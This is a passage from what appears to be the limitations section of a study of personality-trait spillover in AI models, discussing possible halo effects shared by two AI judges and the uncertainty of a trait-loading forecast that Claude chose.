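A single model judged all the answers. A second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, agreed closely with it on a sample (a rank correlation of 0.92), but the two could share a halo effect. If they rated every unpleasant answer as more narcissistic, the traits would look more connected than they are. The researchers compared the judge with human raters only in spot checks.

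The forecast is the least settled part. Claude chose the loadings, and a personality psychologist with the full published correlations might have chosen others. The psychologist's forecast would have the same limitation, because a table of human traits gives the same forecast for every model and training method, and changing only the model and training method changed the spillover a good deal.
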